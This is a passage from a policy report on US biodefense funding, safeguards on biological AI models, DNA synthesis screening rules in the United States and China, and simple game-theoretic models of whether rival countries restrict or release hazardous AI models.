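| 2023 | 300 | 950 | 820 | 965 | 2,735 |
| 2024 | 100 | 1,015 | 825 | 980 | 2,820 |
| 2025 | – | 1,015 | 825 | 980 | 2,820 |
| 2026 | – | 1,050 | 850 | 1,000 | 2,900 |
| 2027 (president's request) | – | 760 | 725 | 1,000 | 2,485 |

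The BioMADE column covers only the $400 million for plants, so a dash does not mean BioMADE received nothing that year. The 2027 figures include staff costs that the president wants to move to another part of ASPR's budget, so they are comparable with earlier years. The table leaves out tens of billions of dollars in emergency money for COVID-19.

These three programs also prepare for chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. BioShield, for example, buys treatments for nerve agents and burns. The table's figures are therefore higher than what the government spends on biological threats alone. Even so, the programs receive much more than BioMADE. In 2026 they received $2.9 billion, nearly as much as NSCEB's whole plan would cost a year on average.

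That is still far less than the agencies say they need. ASPR (2026) reports that the stockpile's budget "has not kept pace" with the cost of its full requirements, and up to 13 more products are due to be added to the stockpile by fiscal 2029. CIDRAP News' *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* describes a request for $33.2 billion over three years for BARDA, including its purchases of countermeasures. At 2026 funding levels, BARDA would receive $5.3 billion, or 16% of the request. An agency's estimate of its own needs is bound to be high, because the agency doesn't have to identify what the government should cut to pay for them.

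The industry's request is smaller. For 2027, the Alliance for Biosecurity, a coalition that includes countermeasure companies, asked for $1.4 billion for BARDA, $1 billion for BioShield and almost $1.6 billion for the stockpile. The total is about 38% more than the three programs received in 2026.

### The canceled mRNA projects

The government can cancel a project even after Congress has funded it. On 5 August 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS 2025) announced that BARDA would wind down its development of mRNA vaccines. These vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, and manufacturers can adapt them quickly to a new disease. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025).

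The department ended some contracts, including one with Emory University, and removed the mRNA work from others. It also turned down proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur. It let a few projects near completion continue, but told BARDA's investment partner to stop buying shares in companies for mRNA work, CIDRAP News reported. In May the department had already canceled a contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine (worth $776 million, according to Feed Strategy).

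The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, according to Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr. Pulls Back on mRNA Projects as Vaccine Shakeup Continues* (2025). Most vaccine researchers disagree. Protection against COVID-19 infection faded within months, but large studies found that the vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death.

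Michael Osterholm, who directs the infectious disease center that publishes CIDRAP News, called the decision one of the worst he had seen in 50 years of preparedness work. Manufacturers still grow most flu vaccine in chicken eggs, which limits how fast they can respond to a new strain. The department has ruled out new projects with one of the fastest vaccine technologies, but in its 2027 request, ASPR still asks for vaccines on technologies that can "rapidly pivot" to any threat.

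BARDA's appropriation rose by $35 million in the next fiscal year. The cancellations damaged its mRNA program, but the agency kept its funding and can use it for other countermeasures. Its investments contributed to ten new approvals or licenses in fiscal 2025, against a target of four, though some of the money came from earlier emergency funds.

### Preparedness law, disease surveillance and AI testing

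The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, first passed in 2006, sets many of the rules for biodefense programs, and Congress normally renews it every few years. Several of its provisions expired in September 2023. A spending deal in December 2024 included a renewal, but congressional leaders dropped it when the deal collapsed. The lapse did not stop funding, because Congress can fund a program whose authorization has expired, and ASPR lists the authorizations for BARDA and BioShield as indefinite. But renewing the law was one of the most direct ways Congress could improve preparedness, and both parties had usually supported it.

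Money for disease surveillance is harder to add up, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spreads it over many programs. One of them is wastewater monitoring, which can reveal an infection before many patients see a doctor. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the CDC's national wastewater system from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. BARDA has begun a project on tests that read all the genetic material in a sample. Such tests could identify a pathogen nobody has seen before, including one designed with AI.

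The federal government spends very little on testing AI models for biological risk. In fiscal 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models for several kinds of danger. NSCEB wanted to give NIST an average of $178 million a year for standards, mainly to make biological data ready for AI. Some of that money would pay for safety standards, but most would help developers build better biological models. NSCEB had complained that the government took a year after ChatGPT's release to create the institute.

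### Whether competition with China raised funding

For biodefense, the timing does not support the claim. Funding for the three ASPR programs grew by 32% between fiscal 2021 and 2023, but Congress passed the 2023 budget in December 2022, four months before SCSP published its biotechnology plan and more than two years before NSCEB's final report. COVID-19 is a much better explanation for that growth. From 2023 to 2026, as the competitive argument spread, their funding grew by only 6%, less than inflation.

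For 2026, President Trump requested $2.83 billion for ASPR, and Congress provided $3.69 billion, or 31% more. The same spending law also covers labor and education, and Congress gave its programs as a whole 30% more than the president had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. ASPR's budget rose by nearly 2% from the year before, and the whole group's rose by 0.3%. Biodefense fared slightly better than the group as a whole, but the difference is too small to show that concern about China had much effect.

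The competitive argument is a more plausible explanation for the manufacturing funding. BioMADE describes the money Congress provided in 2023 as a "down payment" that will bring back manufacturing jobs and preserve American leadership in the bioeconomy. Some members of Congress had been making the same argument since about 2021, so it could have helped secure the first $300 million. But the pandemic had also made people worry about supply chains, and members of Congress like factories in their own states. These motives are difficult to separate. NSCEB's report cannot have caused the appropriations, because they came before it.

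Other causes explain much of what happened to biodefense after 2023. People grew tired of thinking about pandemics, which would make Congress less willing to add money regardless of its views on China. Distrust of vaccines explains why the health department singled out mRNA projects. The Trump administration also wanted to cut most domestic programs, so its low budget requests for ASPR were part of a wider effort.

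The mRNA cancellations also show that the argument for competing with China does not always protect a program. The United States had a clear strength in mRNA and China was investing heavily in it, so a government intent on beating China had an unusually strong reason to keep the projects. The US government canceled them anyway, mainly because its health secretary distrusted the vaccines.

Supporters of the competitive argument can reply that biodefense might have lost even more funding without it. Nobody can rule this out, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done had it never heard the argument. A study could compare members' votes on biodefense spending with how often they had spoken about China, after allowing for party and local industry. A clear link among members who had shown little earlier interest in pandemics would be good evidence for the supporters.

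### When the two compete for money

There is little sign that BioMADE's funding came at the expense of biodefense, though some critics suspect that money for factories did. BioMADE is funded through the defense spending bill and BARDA through the health spending bill. Separate subcommittees write these bills, each within its own limit, so money for a pilot plant does not come directly out of vaccine development.

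The president's 2027 request contains a more direct trade-off, because both sides are in ASPR's budget. It would cut BARDA by $290 million, or 28%, and BioShield by $125 million. It would also end $240 million in grants that help hospitals prepare for emergencies, and close the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 volunteers.

The "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" budget line would rise from $2.4 million to $327 million. Despite the line's name, the new money would go to the reserve of drug ingredients that Trump ordered in 2025 and to related work on making medicines in the United States. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* states that the increases support domestic manufacturing and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and that the budget would cut funding for medical countermeasures.

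The reserve has some value for biodefense because it could supply antibiotics during an attack or outbreak. It would help much less against a new virus, which would require the kind of research that BARDA supports. The request is the clearest sign so far that officials are moving money from biosecurity in the older sense to the newer one.

But Congress may not accept this request. For 2026, the president also proposed cutting BioShield and ending the hospital grants, but Congress raised BioShield's budget and kept the grants. If Congress funded the reserve in 2027 without cutting BARDA, the competitive argument would have added to preparedness. If it funded the reserve and cut BARDA, the critics would have a much stronger case.

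### Whether factories count as preparedness

Defenders of spending on biomanufacturing argue that factories are a form of biodefense. A country can design a vaccine in days and still lose many lives if it cannot make enough doses. NSCEB says its proposed research on scaling up production could help with rapid vaccine production and new types of vaccine. It wanted $90 million of that research money to go toward ingredients such as amino acids, for which American factories depend on foreign suppliers. ASPR seems to agree in principle, because it runs a consortium to expand domestic manufacturing of countermeasures and counts this as part of BARDA's work.

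The argument applies less well to BioMADE's plants, which are for industrial products such as chemicals and materials. Their tanks and trained workers might help produce enzymes or raw materials in an emergency, but an injectable medicine needs sterile facilities and a process that regulators have approved. A company cannot add these in the first weeks of an outbreak. Defenders have in mind plants more like the drug factories in NSCEB's recommendation 2.3b, a center for new ways to make medicines. NSCEB wanted $120 million for the center, less than 6% of the money it proposed for manufacturing.

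Even a factory designed for emergencies may fail. In 2012 the US health department hired Emergent BioSolutions to keep a plant in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the plant contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from another vaccine, ruining up to 15 million doses. Regulators halted production for months, and the government ended its contract with the company in late 2021.

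A government that wants to count a new factory as preparedness could sign a contract specifying what the plant must make in an emergency and how quickly. It could also pay for regular drills and inspections before an outbreak. Those costs recur every year, and they are easier to cut than funding for a half-built plant.

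## Which restraints on biological AI models exist in the United States and China

Because there is so little federal money for testing AI models, developers in the United States mostly decide for themselves which restraints to adopt. They can leave dangerous data out of training, test models before release and limit who may use them. Companies that make DNA can also check orders before a design becomes physical material. By late 2026 the federal government had begun to require only the DNA checks, and only for people spending federal life-science money.

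### How common safeguards are

The largest survey is Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, searched for papers describing biology-related models released since September 2024. It used language models to filter about 34,000 search results and extract details of 1,196 models, and its staff checked by hand every model that seemed to have a safeguard. The 1,196 models include the leading general-purpose models as well as biological AI models.

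Only 3.2% of the 1,196 models had any documented safeguard. The share was 95% among the leading general-purpose models and 1.4%, or about 17 models, among all the others. Of those 17, roughly 11 used safety techniques after the main training, six filtered their training data and one filtered its outputs, with some overlap. An earlier survey of 375 biological tools, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), also found safeguards in 3%.

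About half of the models in Epoch's survey design proteins or small molecules, and many of those could do little harm, so these figures don't mean that nearly every biological model is dangerously unprotected. Epoch also counted only the safeguards that developers had documented and did not judge whether they worked.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the tools that need safeguards most. Their 2025 Global Risk Index began with 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, according to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). The team sorted the tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and chose 57 of the most advanced. It then scored each one for its maturity, its availability and any abilities that someone could misuse.

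RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that someone should examine them case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report* states that 61.5% of the high-concern tools, or eight of the 13, are fully open source. Because the research team deliberately picked advanced tools, these results do not apply to biological tools in general.

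RAND is building a successor that will track new tools continuously, since a one-time index soon goes out of date. It plans to publish summaries and share detailed assessments only with trusted governments. It will also offer developers a calculator to estimate the risk of their own models, though a good result won't certify that a model is safe.

### Training data

A model is usually worse at predicting how a virus behaves if its training data included no viruses of that kind. Evo 2's developers therefore left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants). EvolutionaryScale removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data for the open-weight version of ESM3.

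Both exclusions weakened the released models in the way their developers intended. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) reports that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans, and that ESM3 became noticeably worse on virus-related tests. The exclusions also made the models less useful to scientists working on vaccines against the same viruses.

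Each developer currently decides what to leave out. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a common scale for grading pathogen data by what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of particular concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | The general makeup of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave |
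| 3 | How viruses that could infect people spread and cause disease |
| 4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones |

Level 0 data would stay open to everyone. For the most hazardous data, approved scientists would run their code on a secure computing system instead of downloading the data, and could take out only results that had been checked. OpenSAFELY in England handles health records this way, but such systems have rarely been used to train large AI models.

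The proposal focuses on new data because, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. Governments would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when scientists need to share data quickly.

More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this general kind, but the proposed levels may not be in the right places. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most hazardous data is experimental data linking a virus's genes to its effects. They acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If that approach works widely, a system that guards mainly experimental results would protect the wrong data. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without each type of data and comparing the results.

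The US government is assembling more scientific data for AI through its Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, which aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets. The project would be a good place to try hazard grades, because the government could set the terms of access before outside scientists had copied the data.

### Testing before release

Developers of the leading general-purpose models now routinely test for dangerous biological abilities before release. Epoch AI found that the developers of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro had all done so. Evo 2's developers also assessed its risks, but few developers of specialized models do. Of all the models surveyed, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment, such as a consultation with biosecurity experts, and 2.3% had been tested for dangerous abilities.

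Part of the reason may be that universities build most of these models and rarely have a safety team. The models are also harder to test than chatbots. An expert can read a chatbot's answer and grade it, but the only sure way to learn whether a newly designed virus works is to make it, which could be more dangerous than releasing the model. Developers can instead test models against measurements scientists have already made, though such tests reveal less about entirely new designs.

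The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the federal government, depends on developers' cooperation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release. Later that year it asked for comments on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) is the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's reply. So the federal center had considered specialized models as well as chatbots, but it could not require anyone to submit a model.

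President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not change that. Its short section on biosecurity has three main measures:

- make institutions with federal research money use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, and enforce the requirement;
- help suppliers share information about customers who may be fraudulent or malicious;
- have the center work with security agencies and researchers to build and update tests of AI models for national-security risks.

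*Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, welcomed the plan's attention to screening. The plan does not call for developers to exclude pathogen data or withhold the weights of biological models. In another section, it encourages developers to release open-weight models.

California goes a little further than the federal government. A state law that took effect in January 2026 makes the largest AI developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in the abandoned export rule, so it also excludes even the largest biological models.

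### Managed access instead of open weights

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can decide who uses it and for what. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a range of release options, from fully open weights, through access for approved researchers, to a service run on the developer's own computers. Customers of such a service send requests and receive results but never get the model. The developer can watch for suspicious use and withdraw access, neither of which is possible once people have downloaded the weights.

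Google DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI offer some of their strongest biological capabilities only to customers they have approved. The companies chose these restrictions themselves, and US export controls generally do not stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

Managed access is still rare among biological models. In Epoch AI's survey, only 3.8% of models were available solely through a managed-access service, while 23% had open weights and 58% had published code for running them. Openness lets other scientists check models and adapt them to new problems, and about a fifth of the models in the survey were adaptations of existing ones.

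In January 2026 Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed a compromise in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Developers would match the level of access to the risk of the tool. Users of riskier tools would have to prove more about who they are, but developers would also have to keep access fair for legitimate researchers. That could be difficult. A scientist at a small university in a poor country may have a good reason to use a tool but no well-known institution to vouch for her, and a laboratory that built the tool with one grant may have nobody to review her application.

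In August 2026 RAND published nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that they include protecting biological tools and datasets.

### Checks on DNA orders in the United States

Someone with a harmful design must still obtain the physical DNA. Gene synthesis screening uses software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. It can catch a harmful order regardless of which model, if any, helped with the design, provided that the software detects the danger.

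The US government first issued guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The framework described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* made screening a condition of federal funding, but the system still relied largely on trust because suppliers vouched for their own screening.

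Officials missed the August 2025 deadline for replacing that framework. More than 400 days after President Trump ordered the change, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, wrote that it was still unclear whether a new one existed (Office of Senator Ossoff (2026)). The White House finally issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, its main rules are:

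- **Suppliers.** Anyone spending federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) and keep records for at least eight years.
- **Machines.** A new benchtop synthesizer, which makes DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
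- **Verification.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences, and test both the software and the suppliers.
- **Penalties.** Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It is stronger than the 2024 framework mainly because NIST will check suppliers' claims. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, called the change real progress in an interview quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. But he warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding.

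The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both federal and private customers may screen everyone, since running two systems would be awkward. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy merely encourages manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines. She thinks screening is necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

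Only Congress can easily extend the rules to everyone. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would make the Commerce Department regulate DNA synthesis. According to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary of the same name, suppliers would have to screen orders, verify customers and undergo audits. Fines could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a narrower House bill from August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat. In November NTI urged Congress to combine the Senate and House proposals into one bill and pass it early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

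Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for it in an open letter in June 2026, and major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. Companies that screen have a commercial reason to want such a law, because they compete with others that save money by not screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also attributes the support to concern about national security in both parties. But she warns that companies could gain too much influence over the rules and that gridlock in Congress could block the legislation.

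Cotton and Klobuchar presented their bill partly as a way to secure American leadership (Office of Senator Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) made the same point when it praised the bill. But unlike the BIOSECURE Act, the bill would regulate American suppliers regardless of who their customers were.

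### Chinese rules and guidance

China's biosecurity law, in force since April 2021, regulates biological research whether or not the government pays for it. The law sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organizations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must get approval or register it with the authorities. Buyers must also register equipment and biological agents on a control list so that officials can trace them, and individuals may not own anything on that list.

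In these respects Chinese law is broader than the American policy on high-risk research, which applies mainly to institutions that receive federal money. But the biosecurity law is older than most of the models discussed here, does not address AI specifically, and does not directly require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. How much it restricts DNA synthesis depends on which equipment and agents officials put on the list and on the rules that ministries write under the law.

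Some Chinese manufacturers screen DNA orders voluntarily. BGI has taken part in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, as has GenScript, a large DNA supplier founded in New Jersey with major operations in Nanjing.

China's main guidance on AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024. The framework warns that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and obtain biological weapons. It advises developers to exclude sensitive data about such weapons from training. The American AI Action Plan does not include this advice. A second version of the framework, from September 2025, treats the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a separate risk and discusses the dangers of open-source models. Neither version is binding, and neither explains whether "sensitive data" would include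 the virus sequences that Evo 2's developers left out.

China's binding rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, mostly cover services for the public. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment, which deals largely with political and other prohibited content. The rules do not cover a laboratory that builds a protein model for its own research.

Chinese scientists have also helped write international guidance. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 came from Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. Under their ten principles, scientists should consider possible misuse throughout their research and when they publish results. The guidelines are a model for institutions' own codes of conduct, so they are binding only where an institution adopts and enforces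 them.

### What Chinese developers publish about biological testing

Few Chinese developers publish an equivalent of the long system cards that American developers release. The main technical reports for DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), two widely used families of open-weight models, describe no tests of whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers might test privately, and newer models may come with more information. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments that included testing their models for dangerous behavior.

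The best public tests from China come from a research institute, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In July 2025 it evaluated leading models from several countries and sorted the risks into green, yellow and red zones. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, where developers should strengthen safeguards and control access. It said firmer conclusions would require more detailed study.

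According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Chinese developers have done worse than American ones at stopping their models from giving dangerous biological help. The lack of published tests makes the size of the difference hard to measure. China's preference for open weights makes the question more important, because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after finding a problem. The two countries differ less on specialized biological models, since most American ones also have no documented safeguards.

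### The two countries compared

| Point of restraint | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Voluntary: some developers exclude certain viruses. No federal requirement | Voluntary: national guidance advises excluding sensitive weapons data |
| Testing general-purpose models | Voluntary at federal level, and common. California law requires the largest developers to disclose their methods | Law requires security assessments for many public chatbots, mainly on content. Biological tests are voluntary |
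| Testing biological AI models | Voluntary and rare. No federal requirement | Voluntary; the 2023 rules leave out models that developers do not offer to the public |
| Managed access | Voluntary: some companies approve users. No federal ban on open weights | Mostly the developer's choice; guidance discusses the risks of open release |
| DNA orders | Condition of federal funding, fully in force from October 2027. No federal law for private buyers | Law on tracing listed equipment and agents. Some suppliers screen voluntarily |
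| High-risk laboratory research | Federal funding ban for the most dangerous work; private research largely voluntary | Law requires approval or registration |

Of these restraints, DNA screening is the easiest to imagine both governments adopting. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China and recommends putting screening on the agenda for US–China talks on AI. It argues that screening places very little burden on AI developers and is easier to verify than most promises about models. The claim about verification seems right for the screening software, which inspectors in either country could test with harmless sample orders, but confirming that a supplier uses the software on every order would be harder.

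Hopkins describes a way to spread screening without a treaty. If the United States makes screening a condition of selling to American customers, foreign suppliers that want the business will have to screen too. This could work with many Chinese companies, but less well with any that the BIOSECURE Act cuts off from federally funded buyers.

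## Whether competition with China weakens the case for restraint

Most safeguards on biological AI models are voluntary in both the United States and China. Advocates of stricter US safeguards therefore have to explain why Americans should accept them if China might not.

### The arguments for and against racing

The simplest argument against restraint is that it would let China take the lead. NSCEB expects a "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology and warns that if China gets there first, the United States will never catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made a similar argument about AI, calling China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

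China's progress suggests that leads in biotechnology can be temporary. It was far behind in clinical trials and highly cited papers 15 years ago, and it caught up. This matters to the case for restraint because even a short pause by American developers could be a terrible mistake if a lost lead is permanent.

Another argument for staying ahead is that a lead makes safety easier. A country that is well ahead can take time to test a model without a rival overtaking it. It may also get to write the rules. SCSP argues that the nations that build the main biotechnology platforms, meaning the shared tools and data other scientists rely on, will be best placed to shape the standards for using them. SCSP thinks many advances should be available to the whole world, but it would keep a few sensitive ones away from rivals.

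Bessent adds that a lead gives the United States bargaining power. In May 2026 he said the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss limits on AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The problem with these arguments is that a lead gives a country time for safety only if it is willing to give up some of that lead, and a government that thinks it needs all of its lead will not delay for testing.

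Others think the race itself makes AI less safe. In March 2023 an open letter, which NSCEB cites, called for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments and said developers were caught in an "out-of-control race". Testing takes time, so a developer that fears a rival will release first has a reason to cut it short. Governments could have a similar reason not to require tests.

Developers may find it easier to leave the race than they often claim. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. This is some evidence that a company can slow down under competition, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had done so when a Chinese rival was about to overtake it.

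The last argument is that the two countries share an interest in preventing biological harm, because an outbreak can cross borders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association made this case after unofficial talks between experts from both countries. NTI's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) calls for cooperation to stop non-state groups from misusing biology, "a challenge that no country can manage alone". *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models, which people could misuse to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether the developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

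The experts also agreed that nobody should ever create mirror life, according to NTI. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature, and many scientists fear that immune systems would not recognize them. Agreement was probably easier because nobody has made such an organism and no industry depends on one. Biological AI models already help scientists develop drugs, so countries would give up more by restricting them. Two countries can both want to avoid an outbreak and still each prefer that the other be the one to restrict its models.

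### A model of two countries

A simple game-theoretic example shows when a shared interest is enough to produce restraint. Suppose two countries each decide whether to restrict or release a hazardous capability, such as the weights of an AI model that could help someone design a dangerous virus. A country that releases it gains a benefit, b, perhaps from faster drug discovery. The release also does harm, c, to each country, because someone could use the AI model to start an outbreak that reaches either of them. If both countries restrict, neither gains or loses anything.

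A country's result is therefore:

(b, if it releases) − (c × the number of countries that release)

The table shows one country's result in three versions of the model. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Version | Both restrict | Only the other country releases | Only this country releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small benefit: b = 1, c = 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Large benefit: b = 3, c = 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
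| Small benefit, and a second release adds little harm: b = 1, the first release costs 2 and the second 0.2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1.2 |

When the benefit of releasing is small, each country should restrict whatever the other does. Releasing changes a country's result from 0 to −1 if the other restricts, and from −2 to −3 if the other releases. "China will do it anyway" is therefore not a good reason to release in this case, because each release adds the same amount of harm, and that harm is greater than the benefit.

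When the benefit is large, each country does better by releasing, whether or not the other does. Its result rises from 0 to 1 if the other restricts, and from −2 to −1 if the other releases. So both release and end up at −1, although both could have had 0 by restricting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises whenever b is larger than c but smaller than 2c. If b were larger than 2c, both countries would gain from releasing and would have no reason to agree on restraint.

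Competition can raise the benefit a country sees in releasing a model from small to large. Suppose a model is worth 1 to the United States as a tool for finding drugs, but officials add 2 because releasing it would help American companies stay ahead of China. The model is just as dangerous, but the United States now wants to release it. If the extra 2 is a real gain in security, the country does give up more by holding the model back, but if officials have exaggerated it, they are accepting the danger without the gain that was meant to justify it.

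In the third version, the right choice depends on what the other country does. This version fits open weights best, because once one country has published a model, anyone can download it, and a similar model from the other country adds little danger. A country should restrict if the other restricts, since 0 is better than −1, and release if the other releases, since −1.2 is better than −2.

Each country should therefore restrict only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. If p is the probability that the other restricts, a country's expected payoff is −2(1 − p) from restricting and −p − 1.2(1 − p) from releasing. Restricting is better when p is more than 4/9, or about 44%. An American official who puts the chance that China will restrict at 60% should also restrict, while one who puts it at 30% should release.

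This makes "China will do it anyway" a good argument, but only if the claim is true and the Chinese model is similar to the American one. If the American model could do something dangerous that no published Chinese model can, releasing it would add much more than 0.2.

The prisoner's dilemma also depends on each country having only two choices. Suppose each country could instead give approved scientists access without publishing the weights. With b = 3 and c = 2, this might keep 2.5 of the benefit and cost each country only 0.5. A country would then gain 2 from its own managed access, compared with 1 from its own open release, whatever the other country did. Both would choose managed access and end up with 1.5 each. This example assumes that the access controls work and nobody steals the weights, but it shows that a country can sometimes limit a danger without giving up most of the benefit.

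The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once. A government may not control every university and company that builds AI models. Countries also deal with each other for years, so one could reward the other's restraint or respond to a release with trade restrictions. With b = 3, releasing leaves a country only 1 better off than restricting, so a penalty larger than 1 would deter release. The threat would have to be credible before the release, because nobody can recall published weights.

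### How a lead and hostility affect safety

*Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a better-known model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. A higher safety level makes the team slower.

The model includes a measure of "enmity", or how much each team minds losing to a rival. At 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself. At 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. If there are two teams and each knows the other's abilities, the result is:

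leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

The lead is the difference in the teams' abilities, measured in the same units as safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader were more careful, the other team would prefer to cut its own safety and win. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 while leaving enmity at 1 has the same effect.

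Both sides of the argument about racing can therefore use this model. Supporters of a larger American lead are right that it can leave more room for safety, and their critics are right that hostility reduces that room. A policy of slowing China down could increase both the lead and the hostility, and if it doubled both, safety would not improve.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams can take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities, which is a reason for governments to be careful about what they share. Sharing methods for testing a model could make both countries safer, while learning that a rival is nearly level could make each of them hurry.

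Their model assumes that the race has one winner and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. These assumptions are close to NSCEB's fear that a country that falls behind will never catch up. They fit biological AI models less well, because there is no obvious finish line and a published model can be dangerous even if it comes from the country in second place. The two-country model above fits biological AI better, though it leaves out how a lead affects testing.

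### What NSCEB says about moratoria

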